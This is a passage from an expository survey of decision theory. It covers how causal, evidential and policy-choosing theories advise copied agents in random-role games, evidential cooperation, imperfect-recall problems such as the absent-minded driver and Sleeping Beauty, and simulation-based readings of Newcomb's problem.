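Suppose only the player in role A has a choice. It can pay 1 to give 10 to the player in role B, or keep its money. If both copies have the policy of giving, the player in role A gets −1 and the player in role B gets 10, so each copy's expected payoff before the coin assigns the roles is (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. If both have the policy of keeping the money, the expected payoff is 0.

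CDT and EDT each change their advice at some point, but not at the same point.

*Before the copying*, the agent's choice of a policy will cause both copies to have that policy. Under both CDT and EDT, giving is worth 4.5 and not giving is worth 0, so both theories favour giving.

*After the copying but before the toss*, each copy chooses what it will do if it lands in role A. Let q be its credence that the other copy would give. Under CDT, q is held fixed, so a policy of giving is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 10q = 5q − 0.5, and a policy of keeping is worth 5q. Keeping is better by 0.5 whatever q is. Under EDT, the other copy is expected to choose the same policy because it has the same inputs, so giving is still worth 4.5 and keeping 0.

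*After the toss*, the player in role A knows its role. Giving costs it 1, and the player in role B can't do anything in return. Giving may be evidence that the other copy would also have given in role A, but the other copy isn't in role A. EDT therefore compares −1 with 0, as CDT does, and both recommend keeping the money. A policy-choosing theory still compares policies as of before the toss, so it recommends giving.

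| Theory | Before copying | After copying, before the toss | Once A knows its role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Give (4.5 against 0) | Keep (better by 0.5) | Keep (0 against −1) |
| EDT | Give (4.5 against 0) | Give (4.5 against 0) | Keep (0 against −1) |
| Policy-choosing theory | Give (4.5 against 0) | Give (4.5 against 0) | Give (4.5 against 0, before roles) |

The table also shows when each theory recommends itself for use in role A. Before the copying, CDT is self-undermining, because following it in role A leads to keeping the money, and by CDT's standards at that time it is better for both copies to give. After the copying, CDT is self-recommending. EDT recommends itself at both times in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but here it is self-undermining until the copy learns its role. Until then, it recommends adopting another theory that would make the player in role A give.

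The policy-choosing theory recommends its own adoption at all three moments, assuming that its prior viewpoint comes before the toss and that it treats the two copies' policies as varying together. A causal version with a viewpoint between the copying and the toss would recommend keeping the money, for the same reason CDT does.

A follower of EDT who lands in role A can defend keeping the money. The figure of 4.5 includes an even chance of being in role B, and she now knows that she isn't. Paying would only benefit someone she doesn't care about. A policy-chooser will compare the payment to insurance. Two farmers might agree in the spring that whoever has the better harvest will compensate the other, and in the autumn the luckier one would rather not pay. Unlike the farmers, who can sign a contract, the copies have none, so the policy-choosing theory requires the player in role A to treat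 a good plan as binding even though nobody will enforce it. EDT and theories that choose policies differ mainly on whether that is rational.

EDT's advice also depends on nobody else's behaviour being correlated with A's. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that an agent can have reason to help someone who cannot help her in return, because her decision may be correlated with those of third parties who can help her. Suppose many copies stand in a circle and each can give up 1 so that the next receives 10. No copy can return the favour to the one that helped it, but if they all decide alike, giving leaves each with a net gain of 9, so EDT recommends it.

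### Information that makes everyone worse off

In the one-sided game, EDT's advice changes because the copy learns something true and relevant. Oesterheld uses the phrase "lack of knowledge is evidential power" for cases where such information doesn't help, contrary to what we usually expect. He illustrates it with a game for twenty similar people. Each player can either cooperate, which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. If all of them cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if all defect, each gets $5.

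Then a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the answers tells each player what the others will do. A player who trusts this prediction no longer learns anything about the others from her own choice, so EDT recommends defecting, and would do so even if the postal worker had told her that everyone else was cooperating. Each player can use the information to earn $5 more for herself, but since all of them receive it, they all defect and lose the $38.

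The postal worker learns about the other players' moves, while a copy in the random-role game learns its own position from the coin. In both cases, the player's choice is then no longer evidence of something that would benefit her. Oesterheld concludes that it would be better to commit before receiving the information, and favours making this a general feature of one's decision theory.

### Whose payoff counts before the copying

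The first column of the table assumes that the agent, before she is copied, values the payoff of a *random successor*, so each copy's payoff counts for one half. A "selfish" agent need not value the payoffs this way.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares selfish copies to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They would describe their preferences in the same words, but "my country" refers to a different place for each. Likewise, both copies want "everything to me", so each wants the gains for itself. Armstrong adds that "selfish" is not clearly defined for copied agents, because a selfish agent might identify with a body or with a psychology, and these two kinds of selfishness can lead to different decisions.

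In the one-sided game, several versions of the assumption give the same advice:

- If the agent values a random successor's payoff, giving is worth 4.5.
- If she values the sum of both successors' payoffs, giving is worth 9.
- If she cares only about whoever has her present body, giving is again worth 4.5, because that person has an even chance of landing in either role.

The advice does change if she cares only about her present body and knows it will be in role A. She then loses 1 by giving and gains nothing. If she thinks neither copy will be her and cares about neither, the outcome doesn't matter to her.

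A comment on Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes a smaller version of the problem. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist values the first option at ½ × 1 = 0.5 and the second at ½ × 2 = 1. But the choosing copy will take the 1 unit for itself. The commenter concludes that the egoist would want to become a different kind of agent before being copied.

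A defender of CDT might answer that the copying has changed the agent's aims, since she used to care about both successors and now each successor cares only about itself. Meacham's test of self-recommendation excludes agents who expect their aims to change. This reply is fair if the agent values a random successor or the sum. It is weaker if she cares about her present body throughout, because the original's aims then stay the same, yet CDT still recommends giving when asked before the copying and keeping when asked afterwards.

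EDT doesn't have this defence for what happens at the toss. Each copy wants its own payoff both just before and just after the toss. It only learns which role it has, and it updates on this in the standard way. So a change in aims doesn't explain why EDT fails to recommend itself between the copying and the toss.

Dai's post considers what an agent should do if its observations have narrowed its concern in this way. It could freeze its current values, or decide that the narrowing was a mistake and restore its earlier ones. An agent that restored the values it had before its first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't settle which option is right.

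### A game in which both roles can help

Now suppose that both players can help. Let x = 1 if the player in role 1 helps and x = 0 if not, and define y the same way for role 2. The player in role 1 gets 9y − x, and the player in role 2 gets 10x − y. Helping therefore lowers the helper's payoff by 1 in either role. It raises the other player's payoff by 10 if the helper is in role 1 and by 9 if the helper is in role 2.

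| Policy | Role 1 gets | Role 2 gets | Value before roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help in both roles | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Help only in role 1 | −1 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Help only in role 2 | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Help in neither role | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the copying, CDT, EDT and a policy-choosing theory all favour helping in both roles. After the copying, CDT favours helping in neither role, because helping always lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and can't influence the other copy.

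Before the toss, the copies still have the same inputs and so choose the same policy. EDT therefore recommends the best shared policy, which is worth 8.5. After the toss, one copy has learned "I am in role 1" and the other "I am in role 2". Let d be the probability that the other copy helps if this copy helps, minus the probability that the other copy helps if this copy doesn't. In role 1, helping is worth 9d − 1 more than not helping, so EDT recommends it if d is above 1/9. In role 2, helping is worth 10d − 1 more, so EDT recommends it if d is above 1/10.

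These are low thresholds. But the definition of an exact copy doesn't determine d, because it only guarantees that copies act identically when they receive identical inputs. A single program can help on the input "role 1" and refuse on the input "role 2".

There are still reasons to expect a strong correlation. If the roles differed only in name, say a red room and a blue room, swapping the colours in a copy's reasoning for helping in the red room would give equally good reasoning for helping in the blue room. Both copies would then help or neither would, unless the program treated the colours differently. When one role has a 9 and the other a 10, swapping them no longer gives exactly the same problem, but an argument such as "the benefit is much larger than the cost, and my copy is in much the same position" works equally well with either number.

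Oesterheld similarly says that near-copies who receive the same letter in different fonts remain strongly correlated, as long as the differences don't affect anyone's reasoning. Different roles are more likely to weaken the correlation, because players do reason about their roles. If helping lowered a player's payoff by 1 in role 1 and by 8 in role 2, for example, a program could easily help only in role 1.

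Beliefs about d can also be self-fulfilling. A copy that thinks its choice to help is linked to the other's will help, and so will the other copy, which has the same belief. Armstrong calls such beliefs "self-confirming linkings". But copies that think their choices are unrelated will both refuse.

So whether EDT recommends itself before this toss depends on d. If d is above 1/9, followers of EDT help in both roles, as EDT recommended beforehand. If d is below 1/10, they help in neither, and EDT would have recommended adopting a different theory. In the one-sided game, no correlation could have had this effect, because the player in role B had nothing to decide.

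*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a post on LessWrong, makes a related objection to FDT. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma between a guard and an inmate, with roles assigned at random after the copying. The inmate's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

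In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, an agent asks what would happen if its decision function had a different output *for the observations it has actually made*. The guard therefore considers different outputs for the input "guard" while holding the output for "inmate" fixed. Given the inmate's act, the guard does better by defecting, and the inmate defects by the same reasoning. They end up with −1 and 0, whereas they would have had 3 and 4 if both had followed a rule of cooperating in either role. The post concludes that this version of FDT doesn't recommend itself to an agent who expects to play the game.

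The conclusion assumes that the guard counts only the guard's payoff. If the guard judged its output by the value before roles, it would cooperate even if it treated the inmate's act as fixed. Its cooperation would raise the total payoff from 1 to 7 if the inmate cooperates and from −1 to 1 if the inmate defects, so the value before roles, which is half the total, would rise by 3 or by 1. In this game, the guard would therefore only need to set aside the knowledge that it is the guard, without also choosing a whole policy.

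Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote to their paper that they prefer a version of FDT in which agents choose policies, and that this makes a difference in some games with several agents. A commenter pointed this out, and the post's author accepted that the objection needn't apply to that version.

### Roles as labels

Roles can be useful even when they don't change the options or payoffs, because they let copies plan to do different things. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, suppose a coin labels one player A and the other B. Each copy can then follow the policy "cooperate in role A, defect in role B". One gets −1 and the other gets 4, so the policy's expected payoff before the roles are assigned is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Cooperating in both roles gives only 1, and randomising independently gives at most 1.125.

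The labels help by preventing copies from making the same move when they would do better to differ, which sometimes happens when they randomise independently. In the standard dilemma with T = 2, the labels don't help, because mutual cooperation is better on average than a pair of different moves.

But the copy assigned role A now has a reason to deviate from the plan. If B sticks to the plan and defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so CDT recommends defecting. EDT does too if A's choice is no evidence about B's. Suppose instead that the copies either both tend to stick to plans or both tend to deviate. Then deviating is even more attractive to A, because it is evidence that B will also deviate, by cooperating, which would give A 4.

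EDT would recommend cooperating in role A if A expected B to make the same *move*. But then EDT would also recommend cooperating in role B, and the copies would get 1 each instead of an average of 1.5. So a correlation between the copies' moves after the toss can lead them to act alike, but not to the better outcome, in which they act differently and one makes a sacrifice. They reach that outcome only if A carries out its part of the policy because the policy was best before the toss.

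### Why the copies need to choose a whole policy

Setting aside one's own role isn't always enough either, even when the copies' interests don't conflict. Wei Dai showed this with a problem much like the mismatching-pennies game with numbered doors. One copy is numbered 1 and the other 2. Each knows its own number and chooses "left" or "right". Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

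Dai's original version of UDT worked out the best output for the input it had received, by considering what each possible output would imply about the outputs of other copies. Consider copy 1 trying to decide whether to answer "left":

- If "left" from copy 1 implies "left" from copy 2, then "right" presumably implies "right". Both answers look worthless, although the copies could easily have won.
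- If "left" from copy 1 implies "right" from copy 2, then "right" presumably implies "left". Both answers now look worth $10. Copy 1 might as well choose "left", as the first on its list. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning, also picks "left", and they get nothing.

Assigning a 50% probability to each of the other copy's possible answers doesn't help, because both options are then worth $5 and the copies break the tie in the same way.

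In Dai's solution, the agent lists all four policies before considering its own number. Two of them win: "left for 1, right for 2" and "right for 1, left for 2". The agent picks one of these by a fixed rule, such as taking the first on the list, and then looks up what the policy says for its number. Both copies use the same list and the same rule, so they pick the same policy, but because their numbers differ, one goes left and the other goes right. This version is known as UDT 1.1.

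The original version would also work if copy 1 were confident that copy 2 was going to choose "right", because copy 1 would then choose "left". But nothing in the original procedure gives copy 1 this belief, and anyone who supplied it would already have had to solve the problem.

The same difficulty can arise when the players want to act alike. Suppose that each copy gets $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. If their policy is to press button 1 in both roles, changing the button for just one role would reduce their payoff to nothing. They can improve the policy only by changing the button for both roles at once.

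Laslier gives a general account of this difference, using a player who gives weight κ to the supposition that the other player follows the same policy as she does, and weight 1 − κ to the other player's actual policy. With κ = 0 she reasons like a follower of CDT, and with κ = 1 like a copy choosing a policy for both. Laslier proves that if a policy is an equilibrium for such players in the random-role game, its two acts are also an equilibrium of the original game between *altruists*, each of whom counts the other's payoff at κ times her own. (The published version, Laslier (2023), states this for policies that don't randomise.) Copies who choose before they know their roles can therefore behave like altruists without being altruists.

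The converse is false, because altruists consider changing one act at a time, while a player choosing a policy also considers changing both. In Laslier's example, a prisoner's dilemma has T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Let κ be 0.3 and suppose that the other player always cooperates:

- Cooperating in both roles is worth 2.
- Defecting in just one role is worth 0.7 × 2.25 + 0.3 × 1.25 = 1.95.
- Defecting in both roles is worth 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.05.

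Altruists who weight each other's payoffs at 0.3 would keep cooperating, because their threshold is 0.25. The player choosing a policy would defect in both roles, because cooperation is stable for her only if κ is at least 1/3. Exact copies choosing before the toss have κ = 1, so they cooperate. But the example shows that examining the parts of a policy separately can make the policy look better or worse than it is.

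### Unequal positions without a coin

Dai concluded from the problem with the numbered copies that if reasoning about correlations doesn't always lead copies with the *same* aims to a good outcome, it probably won't always lead agents with different aims to a good and fair one. Such agents may need an explicit way of combining their preferences.

In a random-role game, the coin gives each copy an even chance of each role, so both payoffs get equal weight. Many correlated agents have no such coin, because they have always been in different positions. Oesterheld considers agents in parts of the universe too far apart to interact. One of them cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. It can do a bit more for its own aim, worth 1 to it, or do something worth 100 to agents with other aims, such as creating a happy society full of art. Elsewhere, an agent who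 cares about art already has plenty of it and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If their decisions are correlated, each has evidential reasons to help the other.

Oesterheld argues that the agents should decide how much to help each other by all maximising the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give everyone equal gains from the compromise. Suppose they used different sums, so that one agent would give up one unit of art to prevent one more unit of suffering, while another would give up three. The first agent could then prevent one more unit of suffering, at a cost of one unit of art, and the second could prevent one less, which would free up three units of art. The amount of suffering would be unchanged, and there would be two more units of art. Such improvements are available as long as the agents trade off their aims at different rates.

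Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* proves the general result but argues for a different way of choosing the weights. One proposal is to put everyone's utility functions on a common scale, for example by giving them the same variance, and add them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than they would have been without any compromise. He suggests the *Nash bargaining solution* instead, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

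Suppose that the players in the games above have always known their roles, and that nobody helps without an agreement. In the game with the 9 and the 10, the bargaining solution is for both to help, since no other choice gives a higher product of gains than 8 × 9 = 72. In the one-sided game, the player in role A can't gain anything, so there is no bargain and no gift. In the dilemma with T = 4, "A cooperates, B defects" is also ruled out, because A would get −1 instead of 0. Copies who choose before the toss would favour both the gift and "A cooperates, B defects", because each accepts an even chance of losing 1 in return for an even chance of winning much more. A player who already knows that she is in role A has no chance of winning.

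The bargaining approach has its own difficulties. These agents never negotiate, so it isn't clear what "without an agreement" means for them. Treutlein also shows that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating among themselves. The gains depend on the agents' beliefs too, because an agent who thinks that few others have different aims expects little help from them and has little reason to help them. In one of Treutlein's models, where each agent's utility is the square root of the resources devoted to its aim, the gains from trade shrink roughly with the square of the agents' credence in the other type. They shrink more slowly if utility is logarithmic.

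Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, asks a different question, namely what it means for players in unequal positions to act alike. Players in equal positions can simply do the same thing, but this may be impossible or unfair when their positions differ. Grillo counts the players' strategies as alike if together they divide the gains from cooperation equally, or in some fixed proportion. Each player then asks what would happen if everyone acted like her in this sense. The outcome is better for all the players than the Nash equilibrium, an improvement that other theories of this kind don't guarantee.

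In the game with the 9 and the 10, if both players always help, role 1 gets 8 and role 2 gets 9. The gains are divided equally if role 2 always helps and role 1 helps with probability 10/11, which gives each an expected payoff of about 8.09. A player who knows she is in role 1 will prefer this to 8, but copies who haven't yet tossed the coin will prefer always helping, because it gives each of them an expected payoff of 8.5.

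## Beliefs about which copy one is

In the random-role games, each copy knew its role and wanted to maximise its own payoff. If instead neither copy can tell which role it has, and both want to maximise a single shared payoff, they face the same problem as one player who acts twice and, the second time, doesn't remember the first. In both cases, the copies or the player follow one policy for both acts, any randomisation is independent between the acts, and the two acts together determine one payoff.

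Game theorists call such problems *games of imperfect recall*. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, mention that in 1957 J. R. Isbell interpreted the forgetful player as an organisation whose agents share interests but act at different times. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, add the case of one agent with several copies, none of which knows what the others have just learned. Results about forgetful players therefore apply to copies if the copies share a payoff.

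### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is a man in a bar planning his drive home. Taking the second exit from the highway gets him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

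If he can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at every intersection, which gets him 1. But when he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He wants to abandon his plan, although he always knew that he would reach an intersection and his aims haven't changed.

He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up in the motel with probability p². From the bar, the policy is worth

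4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3, compared with 1.25 if he tosses a fair coin at each intersection. Whether he will still endorse this policy on the road depends on his decision theory and on how likely he thinks it is that he has reached the second intersection.

### Thirding and halving

Philosophers usually discuss such beliefs using Adam Elga's *Sleeping Beauty* problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

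"Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake up and so has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because in a long series of such experiments only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. The two rules apply to other cases as follows:

- *Thirding* weights each place the agent might be by how often, on average, she is there.
- *Halving* keeps the prior probability of each whole course of events in which her present situation arises, and divides it equally among the places in it where she might now be.

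A driver who continues with probability 2/3 always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second 2/3 of the time. Thirding therefore gives them probabilities in the ratio 3:2, or 3/5 and 2/5. Under halving, the trips that end at the first exit keep their probability of 1/3, and the other trips split their 2/3 equally between the two intersections. This gives the first intersection 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 and the second 1/3.

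### Why thirding suits CDT

CDT evaluates what the driver does at this intersection and holds fixed what he does at the other. Suppose that his policy is to continue with probability p. If he is at the first intersection, continuing instead of exiting raises his expected payoff from 0 to p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. If he is at the second, continuing lowers it from 4 to 1. Thirding weights these two effects in the ratio 1 : p, so the overall advantage of continuing is proportional to

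(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p

At p = 2/3 this is zero, so continuing and exiting are both worth 8/5 to him, and he has no reason to depart from his plan. The result agrees with the plan because 4 − 6p is also the rate at which the policy's value, as calculated at the bar, changes as p rises.

A policy is *stable* if an agent who expects to follow it on every other occasion has no reason to depart from it on this one. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, for CDT with thirding, a policy that is best in advance is always stable. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) conclude that there is no paradox. In their view, the driver controls only his action at the current intersection, although he knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other one.

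Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, doubted that this is the only correct analysis. Aumann and his colleagues had said that the driver could control his choice at the other intersection only through a mysterious psychic process. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it would be just as mysterious if changing his mind now were no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. This is the dispute between CDT and EDT, with a later self in place of a copy.

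Thirding also makes beliefs change without any news. At the bar, the best policy is worth 4/3 to the driver. At an intersection, it seems to be worth 8/5, so he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to call off the trip, which he would have thought fair at the bar. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) explain such shifts in *The Forgetful Passenger*. Their passenger rides in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each of two identical intersections, and he can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the first intersection, he thinks the car will pass both with probability 1/4, so the ticket is worth only $25 to him. At an intersection, thirding raises that probability to 1/3, and the ticket is worth about $33.

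He is right to refuse before the first intersection and to buy at each intersection he reaches. He buys 1.5 tickets on average, for $45. Whenever the car passes both intersections he holds two tickets, so his average winnings are ¼ × $200 = $50. The higher probability accounts for his buying more often on the trips where he wins.

### Why EDT with thirding counts an effect twice

For a follower of EDT, the choice at this intersection is evidence about the choice at the other. If he is at the first intersection, raising p therefore has its full effect on the trip, 4 − 6p, which already includes a loss of 3p from missing the second exit more often. If he is at the second intersection, raising p loses him 3, and thirding gives this a weight of p. Altogether he gets

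(4 − 6p) − 3p = 4 − 9p

The loss of 3p from the second exit now appears twice, so he exits too readily. If he set out with p = 2/3, he will want to change to 1/3. The only policy he would stick to is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 from the bar, less than tossing a fair coin. (This calculation keeps his beliefs about where he is fixed while he compares policies. If he recalculates them for each policy, he settles on p ≈ 0.53, which is still too low.)

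Halving solves this problem. It leaves the probability of each whole trip as it was at the bar and only divides it among the intersections on that trip. A follower of EDT who supposes that he continues with probability p therefore expects a payoff of 4p − 3p², as he did before setting out, and chooses p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern with observing that these beliefs give a policy the same value at the bar and on the road.

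A halfer who follows CDT continues more often than he planned to because, given the planned policy, he thinks that exiting is worth ⅓ × 4 = 4/3 and that continuing is worth ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 1 = 5/3.

| Theory and belief rule | Stable probability of continuing | Value from the bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT with halving | about 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT with thirding | 4/9 | 1.19 |
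| EDT with halving | 2/3 | 1.33 |

The same pairings do well when Beauty can bet on the coin. Conitzer's *Games of imperfect recall* presents a pair of bets that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can accept a bet that costs her 12 if the coin lands heads and pays her 13 if it lands tails. At each awakening, she can accept one that pays 11 on heads and costs 10 on tails. A causal halfer finds both bets favourable and accepts them. She loses 1 overall after heads and 7 after tails, because tails means she takes the second bet twice. An evidential halfer turns down the second bet, because she expects that if she accepts it now, she will accept it at both awakenings after tails and lose 20 on it.

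An evidential thirder is vulnerable to different bets. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes she can accept a bet that costs 5 on heads and pays 2 on tails. She expects to win twice after tails, so she values accepting at ⅓ × (−5) + ⅔ × 4 = 1. On Sunday, however, the value of accepting whenever she wakes is only ½ × (−5) + ½ × 4 = −0.5. If she has also accepted a slightly favourable Sunday bet that pays 4.6 on heads and costs 4.4 on tails, she loses 0.4 however the coin lands. In a lecture, Conitzer credits Draper and Pust (2008) and Briggs (2010) with showing that causal thirders and evidential halfers avoid such losses in this problem.

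For EDT, this protection depends on what counts as the same situation. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructed bets that exploit both evidential halfers and evidential thirders. The bets work if Beauty's choice is evidence about what she does when she has different but symmetric information. For example, the choice of a copy in a red room might be evidence about the choice of a copy in a blue room.

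These arguments concern which beliefs work well with a decision theory, not which beliefs are correct. The post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* denies that the betting losses and the double counting are decisive objections to combining EDT with thirding. Some people find thirding compelling for reasons unrelated to decisions. The betting arguments also rely on adding up winnings from different awakenings. Armstrong stresses that the right decision depends on how much the copies care about one another. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy a ticket that pays 1 on tails. She should pay up to 2/3 for it if she wants the largest total, as a thirder's odds suggest, but only up to 1/2 if she wants the largest average per awakening.

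### When a stable policy isn't the best one

Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem says that the best policy is stable, but not that every stable policy is best. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, has an example that doesn't depend on thirding or halving. Beauty will wake exactly three times, with no memory of the other awakenings, and press Left or Right each time. Her total payment depends on how often she presses Right:

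| Presses of Right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | $200 | $300 | $0 | $100 |

Suppose she can't randomise, and is sure that she does the same thing on the other two occasions. If she presses Left on those, pressing Right now gets her $300 instead of $200. If she presses Right on those, pressing Right now gets her $100 instead of nothing. CDT therefore recommends Right each time, so she gets $100, whereas always pressing Left would have paid $200.

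This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the player can randomise. If Beauty can randomise, her best policy is to press Right with a probability of about 15%, which is worth about $221. CDT with thirding endorses this policy. But always pressing Right is also stable, because CDT gives her no reason to stop if she expects to do it.

A theorem by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) explains why this happens. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate it in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, a policy is stable for CDT with thirding if and only if the value in advance does not slope upward from that policy towards any available act. The best policy meets this condition because it maximises the value in advance. Other local maxima also meet it, and so can local minima, because the slope can be zero there too. *The Computational Complexity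 of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) identifies the stable policies with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of optimisation theory.

CDT with thirding can't go wrong this way in what Conitzer calls *additive* games, where each act contributes separately to the total payoff and doesn't affect how often the player wakes or what she knows when she does. He proved that a causal thirder always maximises her expected payoff in these games, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. Simple bets are additive, but the driver's problem isn't, because exiting at the first intersection prevents him from reaching the second.

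EDT with halving has a stronger guarantee if the player can't distinguish any of the occasions on which she acts. It then values each policy at its value in advance, so only the best policies are stable. But a worse policy can also be stable when she acts in two situations that she can tell apart. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player chooses left or right twice. When she makes the second choice she has forgotten the first, but she always knows which choice she is making. She gets 1 for choosing left twice, 2 for choosing right twice and 0 otherwise. This version of EDT treats her choice in one situation as settling what she does whenever she is in that situation, but not what she does in the other. If she expects to choose left both times, neither EDT nor CDT gives her a reason to change.

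Copies with a shared payoff are therefore in a better position than selfish copies in a prisoner's dilemma, where CDT rules out cooperating once the copies have been made. When the payoff is shared, each theory, with the right belief rule, permits the policy it would have recommended in advance. But it can also permit much worse policies, so an agent would still rather adopt the rule "carry out the best plan" than "do something stable". According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Aumann and his colleagues reply that the driver can coordinate with himself only when planning, before he sets out. This works for copies if the agent they were made from had already settled on a plan.

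Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two agents, with a coin deciding which of them reaches an intersection first. This game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the driver can get with any strategy. Exact copies can't use this equilibrium because neither can tell which of them is supposed to exit.

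Stable policies are also easier to compute than the best one. For a single player, Tewolde and colleagues report that an algorithm can find an approximately stable policy for CDT in polynomial time if the required precision is modest. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given value, even approximately, is NP-complete. Games with several forgetful players may have no Nash equilibrium, but Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of the kind that Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis suggests.

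### The agent as the predictor's simulation

In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends two-boxing to an agent who believes she can't influence the prediction. Scott Aaronson, Radford Neal and others have pointed out that this belief may be false. If the predictor works by simulating her, the simulation has the same evidence as she does, so she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

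Suppose she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is real. By CDT's own standard it is better by

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500

With these prizes, CDT recommends one-boxing if her credence that she is a simulation exceeds 1/1001, so she needn't think this is likely.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this idea extends. A predictor that is right 75% of the time is easy to model. Depending on a coin toss, it either fills the box at random or simulates the agent once and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent's problem then has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, since she acts once if she isn't simulated and twice if she is. Thirding gives her a credence of 1/3 that she is the simulation, and CDT again recommends one-boxing.

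Their more complicated example is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. The payoffs are 5, 3, 2 and 0, from temptation down to sucker's payoff. Theodora makes her choice twice, forgetting the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

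F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if each time she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it otherwise. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is simulated. CDT endorses three policies for her. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is worth about 2.19 to her, the most of any policy. Never cooperating is worth 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth about 1.68, the least of any policy.

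Cooper and colleagues' general results depend on how the other party's behaviour varies with the agent's policy:

- If the relationship is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients, as F can, some number of simulations reproduces it exactly.
- If it is continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as we like, and some policies that CDT endorses in these models approach the best ones.
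- If it is differentiable, simulations can reproduce the effect of *small* changes in policy. CDT needs no more than this to endorse the best policy.

They also give a belief rule for the differentiable case, "generalised generalised thirding", that doesn't mention simulations. The agent assigns some credence to being each thing that depends on her policy, and more to things that respond more strongly to small changes in that policy. Under this rule too, the best policy is always stable.

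The approach fails if the relationship has jumps, as it would with a predictor that fills the box only for people who are certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues describe a problem with such a jump in which CDT doesn't endorse the best policy under any reasonable beliefs about who the agent is. Her beliefs are reasonable in this sense if she gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, thinks that her act makes that copy's matching act more likely, and gives no credence to being anywhere she has ruled out. They also show that the other parties' random choices have to be independent of one another.

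These theorems show which beliefs would lead CDT to endorse the policies with the best evidential value in advance. A causal decision theorist may not accept that standard for judging policies, and may find the beliefs hard to justify. An agent who knows that the predictor simulates people has an ordinary reason to wonder whether she is a simulation, but it is much less clear why she should think she might be a prediction if she knows that the predictor only reads people's answers to a questionnaire. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act exactly as she does, but this is a substantial claim about personal identity.

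### Whose payoff the simulation cares about

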